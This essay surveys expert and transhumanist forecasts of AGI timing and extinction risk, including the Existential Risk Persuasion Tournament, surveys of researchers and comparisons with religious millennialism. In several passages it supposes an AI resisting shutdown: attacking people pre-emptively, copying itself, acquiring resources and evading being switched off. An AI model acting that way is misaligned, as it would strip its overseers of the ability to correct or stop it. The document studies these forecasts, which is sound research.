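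Ten per cent is also the median in the fourth AI Impacts survey, but the researchers in that survey were given no deadline for the outcome and could count permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. A 10% chance that everyone dies within ten years is a far more alarming claim. The estimates are also not independent, because people tend to repeat a round number they have heard for years. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got the same figure. Since such models learn from what people write, their answers add no independent evidence.

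On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this was not enough. Irving, who puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, argued that the companies could stop without waiting for one another.

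Policy researchers have also taken up Good's question. That month the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and a Cambridge group published a working paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites both this paper and Good's 1965 paper.

Such statements show that a view has become respectable, but not how many people hold it. In September, the campaigning research group Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, including Irving. Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050, and their answers varied widely. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken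 för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the risk at between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and some refused to estimate it because too little is known.

Several prominent researchers reject the reasoning behind the early dates. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because learning to predict text does not teach them how the physical world works or how to plan in it. He expects machines to surpass people eventually, but by another route and under human control. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that current systems fail unpredictably on problems unlike those in their training data. When OpenAI's president hinted in September that its new model, Astra, might mark the beginning of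 AGI, Marcus disagreed. He still favours strict regulation, because an unreliable system can do harm without being superhuman.

Many researchers share these doubts about present methods. In the Cybernews survey, 52% thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 70% thought that superintelligence would. A breakthrough could still come soon, and some systems may pass the critics' tests before anyone agrees on what those systems understand. But if these researchers are right, nobody can predict when AGI or superintelligence will arrive by extrapolating from recent progress.

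In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) questions the idea of an intelligence explosion. He accepts that programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite their own code and even become better at rewriting it, but argues that this does not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. A program might improve itself several times and then run out of easy improvements, which was Hanson's objection in 1998. In the Cybernews survey, 26% of researchers said that recursive self-improvement already exists. They could be right about programs like the Darwin Gödel Machine, but that would not show that the improvements will continue.

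## Studies of why people disagree about timing and danger

Polls seldom show why people disagree about AI. Since 2022, researchers have looked for the reasons by paying people who disagree to argue with one another, and by checking whether sceptics know the arguments they doubt. They recruited forecasters and AI experts rather than members of transhumanist organisations, though many of the experts had ties to effective altruism.

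### Whether sooner means worse

People who expect AI soon might fear it more for two reasons. They may think that early AI is more dangerous, because safety researchers will have had less time to prepare. Or both beliefs may come from a common cause, such as the company people keep, and the date itself may matter little. Take two people with these views:

| | Expects AGI around | Chance of catastrophe if AGI comes before 2050 | Chance if it comes later |
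|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2035 | 42% | 38% |
| Second person | 2075 | 3% | 2% |

Of the two, the person who expects AI sooner is far more worried, but neither thinks the date makes much difference. A survey of many such people would find a strong correlation between expecting AI soon and fearing it, although a delay would reassure hardly any of them.

Nobody seems to have published the correlation between when transhumanists expect the Singularity and how dangerous they think it will be. Someone could still calculate it for LessWrong's readers, because Alexander's surveys asked about both and he released the individual answers. The medians show no sign of a strong link, but the membership changed from year to year, and the question about danger covered every kind of disaster.

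Surveys of researchers are no clearer. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the groups that expected human-level AI sooner also gave higher probabilities of existential catastrophe, with a correlation of −0.89 across the four groups. But four group averages are weak evidence about individuals. The philosophers' date was only two years earlier than the Greek association's, yet the philosophers thought catastrophe was three times as likely. In AI Impacts' surveys, respondents' date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but their median probability of an extremely bad outcome did not change.

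The most direct evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with superforecasters and specialists. In a survey afterwards, the institute asked how likely human extinction would be if AGI had arisen by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the economy just as profoundly. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for the people who answered:

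| Question | 78 superforecasters | 21 to 23 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arises by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arises by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Both groups gave a much higher figure when they assumed that AGI would come by 2070. The wording of the questions may explain this increase, although it looks like evidence that earlier AGI would be more dangerous. The first question was about extinction caused by AI, while the others, as Hadshar quotes them, did not name a cause. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts of all kinds. These figures match the second row exactly, so people who took the question literally may not have raised their estimates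 at all for early AGI.

The deadline would also raise the figure even if the date made no difference to the danger. Suppose a woman thinks that AGI has a 5% chance of killing everyone within thirty years, whenever it arrives. She gives a 40% chance that it arrives by 2070, and otherwise expects it after 2100. Her chance of extinction by 2100 is

0.4 × 5% = 2%

A forecaster who considers early and late AGI equally dangerous would still raise her estimate of the risk to 5% if she learned that AGI will arrive by 2070. To find out whether people think haste itself is dangerous, the institute would have had to compare their estimates for periods of equal length after AGI arrives, for example the thirty years after 2040 and the thirty years after 2080.

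The last two rows use the same wording, so they can be compared directly. Given AGI by 2070, experts put nearly all of the danger before 2100, whereas superforecasters put two-thirds of it in the following century. The experts' figure is six times the superforecasters' for 2100 but little more than twice for 2200. Some of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about how quickly the danger would arrive.

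General pessimism may also be a confounder. Participants who gave high estimates of the danger from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which have no obvious connection to when AGI arrives.

### The persuasion tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts in fields relevant to existential risk. (Hadshar swaps these two numbers, but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI.)

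Ordinary forecasting tournaments reward people for accuracy once the outcome is known, which is impractical for forecasts about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. Participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages, and the institute gave prizes for written reasons that helped others forecast better.

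The institute counted AI as causing extinction if it reduced the world's population below 5,000. The experts in this table are the 29 AI specialists who answered.

| Extinction caused by AI by | Superforecasters (median) | AI experts (median) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The ratio shrinks as the horizon lengthens, which again suggests that timing accounts for part of the disagreement. The ratio of 200 is unreliable, because few people can tell one chance in a million from one in a hundred thousand. The institute found that members of the public gave far lower risks when it asked for odds instead of percentages, and nobody has checked how much this affects experts.

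In the teams' written reasons, sceptics argued that killing everyone would be hard because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. They added that people would defend themselves, and that an AI that wanted resources might look for those resources in space. The worried participants replied that an AI might attack first to prevent people from shutting it down, or might, without any ill will, use up resources that people need. They listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and technologies not yet invented as possible means, and noted that an AI would have to succeed only once. The two groups also disagreed about whether safety research would keep pace with AI development.

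Despite the eightfold gap for 2100, the two groups had similar priorities. Both gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only in the final survey, and only when dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was spending money on these risks. A person can therefore think extinction very unlikely and still want more people to work on preventing it.

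Months of argument hardly changed participants' forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if people were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The same bias could keep skeptics from changing their minds, so it explains why the disagreement lasted better than it shows which side is right.

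Some participants blamed the format when they discussed the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. They had argued in written threads, often with a dozen people, most of them anonymous. One recalled that replies usually took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wished there had been calls where people could examine their assumptions. Among the experts, 51% dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

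The experts were not typical of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. One reader suspected that experts who volunteer to debate existential risk with strangers are especially open to unusual ideas, though nobody has tested this. The tournament gives a more detailed account of people's reasons than any opinion poll, but we can't infer from 29 volunteers how worried AI researchers are in general.

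The institute hoped to use reciprocal scores to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. Participants who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the best-scoring fifth of AI experts, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, but that group had only five people. Superforecasters scored higher overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known, so their higher scores are weak evidence that they are better at predicting the future.

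### Early forecasts against events

By mid-2025 events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four on AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
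| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave each outcome between two and four times as much probability as the other group did. Better language models raised all four results, so they should be counted as one large surprise rather than four. That surprise favours people who expected rapid progress, but it is not evidence about whether advanced AI would kill anyone.

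The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, because both also made mistakes in the other direction. Both expected far cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon dioxide captured from the air than there turned out to be, and the experts were more optimistic. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple extrapolation of current trends.

The institute found practically no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about any of the long-term risks, so neither camp can use the results to dismiss the other. A sharper test of timing will come in 2030, when the institute checks whether Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance that he will at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

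### Eight weeks on AI alone

In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander offered another explanation for the stalemate. He suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months shared with a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. The institute had meanwhile run a follow-up, in April and May 2023, in which 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI spent eight weeks on that subject alone. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

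Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts, whom the institute found through effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median hours spent | Median probability at the start | At the end |
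|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Only six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and the sceptics' arguments had little to do with it. Three of the six credited the attention AI began to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Scholars in other adversarial collaborations seem to have changed their minds a little more readily. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% described some change of belief, 24% none, and 41% called the matter complicated.

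The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find a model able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and years without one would make the concerned less worried. Either answer would bring the camps closer, but the expected gap between a typical pair from opposite camps would shrink only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

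An example from Rosenberg and colleagues shows why one answer does so little. A sceptic puts catastrophe at 1% and gives a 20% chance that some alarming event happens by 2030. If it does, his estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it does not, it falls to 0.41%. The two possibilities average out to his present view:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

The event would more than triple his estimate but still leave it far below 20%. By the project's standards, the question was informative, comparable to the best ones that about half of the participants found.

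Different evidence would also change each camp's views. The concerned would learn most from progress in making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and the sceptics from the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects, which people often cite in debates about AI, would change neither camp's views much. For both camps, one of the most informative signs would be their own colleagues changing their minds. The study could not tell whether this reflects conformity or sensible trust in people who have seen new evidence.

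Surprisingly, sceptics and concerned participants gave almost the same chance, 90% and 88% respectively, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do this, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. Müller and Bostrom's groups had similarly agreed more closely on dates for human-level AI than for superintelligence.

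When the institute extended the period to a thousand years and counted more kinds of disaster, the gap almost closed. The concerned gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being. Because the institute made both changes at once, it is unclear which one brought the camps closer. But "sceptic" is a misleading label for many of these people, who thought AI would probably become extremely powerful and might well do great harm, only much later. They would have seemed almost unworried on a survey with a deadline of 2100, like LessWrong's.

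The two groups based these forecasts on different assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents, and saw AI as the next more intelligent species. They also trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did. Neither assumption is easy to test by 2030, which may be why the search for cruxes achieved so little.

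The institute chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so their average forecast would reflect only how many it invited from each side. The study can explain why they disagree, but it cannot measure how common either view is.

### Whether doubters know the arguments

Most machine learning researchers have never spent eighty hours on the subject, so their doubts could still come from unfamiliarity. Field (2025) examined this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 people with experience or training in machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The rest included about a hundred doctoral students, some of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship he attended.

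Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
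| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of opinion. People in the first group see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off and that others exaggerate the dangers. People in the second see advanced AI as an agent that nobody may be able to control.

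*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls these "two polarized camps", which overstates Field's findings. Field showed that certain beliefs tend to go together, but people can hold a mixture of them. Since 77% of respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

The safety researchers were the most worried and the most confident that existing methods can produce AGI, which fits the idea that people who expect AI sooner fear it more. But all of their averages are multiples of one-seventh, so the group probably had only seven people. Field also asked when people *should* build AGI, not when they expected it. Those who wanted it soon were more likely to believe that AI could be switched off. This is unsurprising, since someone who thinks AI is easy to control has less reason to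 wait.

He also asked how well respondents knew four ideas from safety research:

| Idea | Had at most heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem (making AI reliably pursue human values and interests) | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence (the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as their own survival) | 63% | 21% |
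| Coherent extrapolated volition (building AI to do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 8% |

Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly gives this figure as the share who had heard of it.

People who knew AI safety ideas were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* follows Field in presenting exposure to these ideas as a partial cause of the disagreement.

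The causation could just as well run the other way. Someone who already fears AI has a reason to read about its dangers, and may make a career of studying them. If 23% of the 111 were familiar with scalable oversight, about 26 people were, and four of them agreed with the statement about the off switch. The seven safety researchers were probably among the 26, and their average of 1.29 is so low that none of them can have agreed. Without them, four of the remaining 19 agreed, or 21%. Career choice would then explain some of the gap but not most of it, though these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

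Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People can also accept the idea without knowing its name. While 63% had at most heard of the term, 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, so at least 14% expected these drives despite having little or no familiarity with the term.

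Field ran a small experiment that tested causation more directly. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages to read, then asked about their beliefs again. Three of the passages warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, and people can learn only a little from five minutes of reading.

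Some respondents clearly knew the argument and thought it was bad. One complained that a passage extrapolating from recent progress repeated Kurzweil's mistake of assuming that human-level intelligence will arrive once a chip has as many transistors as a brain has neurons. The institute's sceptics are stronger evidence that people can understand the argument and reject it. They spent a median of eighty hours on the subject, could state the other side's case and finished at 0.12%. But nine of those eleven were superforecasters with a habit of distrusting dramatic predictions, and an engineer meeting the arguments for the first time might respond differently.

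## Interviews, fieldwork and the comparison with religious millennialism

In 2007, almost a third of the WTA's members agreed that a "cataclysmic" change was coming by 2040, but nobody asked them whether they were looking forward to it. Anthropologists doing fieldwork can ask such questions. They talk to people at length and watch them interact, which shows what a belief means to the person who holds it and which other beliefs it depends on. But they usually speak to far fewer people than answer a poll, and they often choose those who are active or articulate, so their work is poor evidence of how many transhumanists expect the Singularity soon, or fear it.

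### Hope and fear in the field

For his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci studied the hope that people will upload their minds into machines or virtual worlds and live for ever. He interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devoted users of Second Life, an online world where people meet through avatars. He concluded that the hope had spread well beyond the transhumanist movement and had influenced gamers' view of the world and even government research funding. The predicted dates come mainly from popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil. Second Life's keenest users had already chosen to spend much of their time in virtual bodies, so their interest in uploading is weak evidence of how attractive other people find it.

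The anthropologist Abou Farman studied "immortalists", people who expect science to extend their lives indefinitely, for *On Not Dying* (2020). He traced their hopes to tensions within secular thought, since people who believe there is no soul, no afterlife and no purpose to the universe must still come to terms with dying. Immortalists respond by treating the self as information, which could outlast the body and take part in the growth of intelligence across the cosmos. The tests of the Maes–Garreau law found little sign that people choose dates for the Singularity within their own lifetimes, as they might if it mattered to them for this reason. Belief in the Singularity can therefore be a great comfort to people without determining the date they give.

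Maisonneuve (2010), a Canadian magazine, described the circle around the Singularity Institute, which began as little more than an email list called SL4, short for "Shock Level 4". The list's few subscribers were transhumanists, extropians and researchers working on general AI, and they awaited what they considered the most critical event in human history with both excitement and intense anxiety. The magazine said they would be like apes watching superior beings appear, except that these apes would have created the beings themselves. Individual respondents' probabilities in the 2011 Winter Intelligence poll showed a similar mixture of hope and fear.

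Another anthropologist attended a two-day transhumanist conference at an old British university and found a more hopeful mood. A philosophical society founded by undergraduates organised it, and about 60 people came, most of them young white men studying philosophy or technical subjects. The society's founder opened by asking what is good and what people should do with new technology. One speaker wanted to phase out suffering by redesigning people to be happier from birth. Audience members brought up *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that keeps its lower classes content with a drug. The speaker answered that low moods go with defeat and subordination, so happier citizens would be more active and less stagnant than Huxley's. Participants later discussed leaving Earth in bodies that might no longer look human.

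These people would appear in a poll as optimists about the future, but they had a bleak view of the present. They thought natural selection had left humans greedy and discontented, and they wanted technology to correct this.

The same anthropologist read LessWrong, mostly without taking part, and treated it as an example of despair about AI. The forum's best-known episode of fear began in 2010, when a member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of the idea for several years, partly because it had distressed some readers. To be frightened by "Roko's basilisk", as the idea became known, a reader had to believe that a superintelligence was likely, that it could identify or recreate people from the past, and that it would have a reason to carry out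 the threat after the threat had had its effect. Most people who worry about AI do not believe all three, and a poll question about how dangerous AI is would not separate them from those who do.

But the episode is weak evidence about LessWrong's typical reader. In Alexander's surveys from 2009 to 2014, the median respondent gave humanity an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without a disaster that kills most people. A fieldworker who reads without posting sees only what people choose to write, and frightened people may write more.

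The most recent of these studies is Jeffrey's (2025) doctoral dissertation from York University in Toronto, *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*. She interviewed transhumanists about their expectations, and engineers, scientists and innovators about whether transhumanist ideas affect their work. She analysed the interviews with grounded theory, a method that develops categories from what people say instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. She studied the effects of forecasts, which can attract investors and set research priorities long before anyone knows whether they are accurate.

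Jeffrey describes transhumanist visions as looking optimistically towards a distant future, in contrast to the dystopias of popular culture, whereas Kurzweil's books describe a future close enough to plan for. Jeffrey also found that transhumanism is flexible enough for people with very different aims to work together, but that the same flexibility splits the movement. One member may be raising money for a product that exists today while another is thinking about minds that nobody will build for centuries, so a single "transhumanist timeline" would average forecasts about very different things.

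### Hughes's four tendencies

Hughes (2008) wrote *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* as both a sociologist and a leader of the movement. He defined millennialism as the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and replaced with a perfect one, and that a redeemer will defeat the wicked and raise up the righteous. He found examples among Jews, Christians, Muslims and Chinese Buddhists. He argued that revolutionary socialism and fascism had the same form, although they appealed to science, the nation or the state instead of God.

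Hughes then asked how such expectations distort people's judgement of technological risks. Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, lists the four tendencies Hughes warned against. The examples in the table come mostly from Hughes's 2012 article.

| Tendency | Likely error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Utopian optimism | Underestimating the danger | Kurzweil |
| Apocalyptic pessimism | Overestimating the danger | De Garis |
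| Fatalist passivity | Treating the future as already settled | People who think no war or ban could stop accelerating progress |
| Exclusive messianism | Leaving everyone's rescue to a chosen few | The Singularity Institute |

In this scheme, optimism and pessimism are mistakes about how things will turn out, while passivity and messianism are mistakes about what anyone can do, so the same person can show more than one tendency. When Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to speed up a Singularity he was sure would be good, he was utopian and messianic. After he changed his mind about the danger, he was apocalyptic and messianic.

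Not all of Hughes's examples fit his categories well. He presents de Garis as expecting a "Terminator" scenario of runaway robots, but de Garis mainly forecast a war between groups of people over whether to build superhuman machines at all. Hughes also picked extreme cases, as he acknowledged, since few singularitarians were as anxious as de Garis or as cheerful as Kurzweil. The institute's successor, MIRI, now fits its category less well than the institute did. Hughes called the institute's plan to build a friendly AI that would protect humanity "magical thinking", because it relied on a few programmers to save everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares now want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, a public policy approach of the kind technoprogressives had always favoured.

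The scheme is also hard to apply without already knowing how dangerous AI is. Calling Kurzweil's view a bias requires knowing that the risk is higher than he thinks, and people who disagree about the risk will put different people in the "utopian" row. The scheme works better as a checklist for examining one's own reasoning. Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, used it this way for his own community. He reminded optimists that scripture does not promise an end to evil when the Millennium comes, and he told fatalists to read prophecies of disaster as warnings that people can act on.

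Hughes was also describing his rivals. In his account, libertarians and singularitarians set out in 2009 to take over the WTA's board and pushed out the left, to which he belonged. His claim that most singularitarians, but only a minority of transhumanists, expected the Singularity by 2050 makes his opponents' central belief look like a sect's. This doesn't make his classification wrong, but a singularitarian sociologist would probably have classified the groups differently.

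### The argument from resemblance

Scholars of religion have made the comparison most carefully. Geraci (2008) argues in the article *Apocalyptic AI* that early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism had three main elements. Believers felt alienated in the present world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to receive purified bodies in which to live there. He found all three in popular books on robotics and AI. Moravec and Kurzweil are frustrated by the limits of the body, look forward to a world transformed by machine intelligence, and expect people to enter it as software or in bodies that do not age. In their accounts, evolution or technological progress replaces God as the guarantee that this will happen.

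Hughes also sees a division between the saved and the lost. In his view, most singularitarians expect themselves and other well-connected technologists to be among the lucky people who merge with superintelligence, but they disagree about how kindly it will treat everyone else. He quotes Moravec's warning that an entity that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and that this may be the routine fate of humans who stay too long on Earth. Hughes cites no survey to support his claim about most singularitarians, and Moravec was unusual in being content to be succeeded by robots.

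Some believers welcome the comparison. Kurzweil included a joke photograph of himself as a street-corner prophet in *The Singularity Is Near*. The futurist John Smart compares his idea of a "global brain", a collective mind of people and machines, to the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's "Omega Point", at which humanity unites with God. In 2006 the Mormon Transhumanist Association published a list of parallels between the Millennium and the Singularity. According to the association, both bring sudden change, transform minds and bodies, and extend life indefinitely, and people can help bring both about.

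The resemblance is real, but writers disagree about what follows from it. Geraci says in *Engineering Prophecies* that the connections with religious prophecy cast doubt on how likely the predictions are. Thelot makes a similar argument in *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) about warnings of catastrophe, which Thelot considers less important as a policy concern than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

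The usual reply is that a forecast can resemble a prophecy and still be true. Writing in the Boston Review in 2017, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil sorted futurists by whether they were optimists or pessimists and whether they believed in a singularity. Scott Alexander complained in *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017) that she told readers what to think about the future without making an argument about it. Her two questions are useful for describing people, and they resemble the two that surveys of transhumanists need to keep separate, but putting a person in a category does not show that the person is wrong.

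A small calculation shows how far the argument from resemblance can go. Suppose that a woman gives the Singularity a 10% chance before she learns that thousands of intelligent people expect it. She thinks such enthusiasm is twice as likely to arise if a Singularity really is coming, so the odds double from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9:

2 / (2 + 9) ≈ 18%

Then she reads Geraci and decides that people would be just as enthusiastic either way, because the story meets an ancient need. She no longer counts their enthusiasm as evidence, so she returns to 10%, but goes no lower because her original reasons are unaffected. If Geraci is right about where the belief comes from, she should assess the believers' arguments rather than count the believers.

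To lower her estimate further, he would need to show that forecasts of this type usually fail. Religious predictions of the end of the world have always failed, so someone who groups the Singularity with them should start from a chance close to zero, but should start much higher if they group it with transformations of human life such as the arrival of farming or industry. The dispute is then about which past events are comparable, and pointing again to the resemblance to religion cannot settle it.

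Hughes notes that in the 1950s both religious and secular people used apocalyptic language to express their fear of nuclear war. The warheads were real, but nobody could have judged the danger from the language. The comparison with millennialism is also so broad that it could apply to almost any dramatic view of AI. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in a reference work on millenarian movements, interprets the hope for a golden age as one form of millennial belief and the fear of extinction as apocalyptic thinking. Only moderate predictions, such as a somewhat better quality of life, fall outside the comparison, but being moderate doesn't make a prediction more likely to be true.

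### What singularitarians say is different

Singularitarians have also argued that the resemblance to religious millennialism is superficial. Hughes quotes a list of differences that he found on Wikipedia's page on singularitarianism and assumes a singularitarian wrote. According to the list, people will cause the Singularity, its outcome is uncertain and depends on what they do, insiders get no special privileges, and the belief rests on evidence.

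The claim about uncertainty is correct for many of the people in this account. The Singularity Institute did not think the outcome was fixed. The general-AI researchers whom Müller and Bostrom polled spread their probabilities over good and bad futures, with a 28% chance of an extremely good outcome and a 24% chance of an extremely bad one. Believers in the Second Coming are not normally this uncertain about whether it will be good or bad.

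The claim about human action is weaker, for two reasons. Hughes points out that most singularitarians treat the Singularity's arrival as practically independent of human choices, even if its outcome is not. Many religious millennialists also believe that people must do part of the work, so human responsibility separates singularitarians from only some religious traditions. Postmillennialist Christians expect believers to build a better world before Christ returns, and CDAMM compares optimism about AI to their view. The Mormon Transhumanist Association suggests that people may perform the resurrection for one another.

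How people respond when a date fails or the evidence changes is a better sign of scientific thinking than whether their claims are testable. Singularitarians can say that their claims are testable, but so were those of William Miller, an American preacher whose followers expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When the day passed, some of them decided that the predicted event had taken place in heaven, and the Seventh-day Adventists grew out of this group. Yudkowsky, by contrast, gave up his date of 2021 and reversed his opinion of what would follow. The AI Futures Project publishes its revisions, whether they move its dates earlier or later. Kurzweil has kept 2029 and 2045 for more than twenty years, although his account of how machines would get there has fared badly. Neither date has arrived, so how he would respond if they failed is not yet known.

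A forecast that the Singularity will cause human extinction is harder to test than a forecast of its date, because nobody would be left to learn from it if it came true. But researchers can test some steps in the argument for extinction, such as whether AI systems try to avoid being shut down. Millennial prophecies seldom include intermediate claims that can be tested in this way.

### A replacement for religion?

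If the Singularity meets the same need as heaven, people without a religion should want it more. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge (2005), in *The Transhuman Heresy*, asked 435 people to judge seven short stories about characters who planned to be frozen, cloned, copied into a computer or transformed in some other way. Among those with no doubt that God exists, 10% thought it a good idea for a character to have his mind scanned into a computer, compared with 28% of everyone else. The figures for freezing were 13% and 28%.

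About four in five people in both groups approved of one of the seven plans, recording one's experiences. Average approval of the other six was about 18% among firm believers and 32% among the rest. Bainbridge had predicted a gap because he thought that real immortality would put churches out of business and that they would resist it. Many religious respondents gave simpler reasons, saying that a computer cannot hold a soul or that God decides when people die.

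His sample exaggerates the contrast. He wanted people with strong views, so he recruited first at a transhumanist conference in 2003 and then at religious colleges and a secular university. Still, about two-thirds of the doubters' judgements were not favourable, so lacking religious faith evidently does not make a person want to become software.

Some transhumanists are also religious. Hughes's *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views* reports that in 2005, 62% of WTA members described themselves as secular or atheist and 24% as religious or spiritual. For the second group, the Singularity would add to religion rather than replace it.

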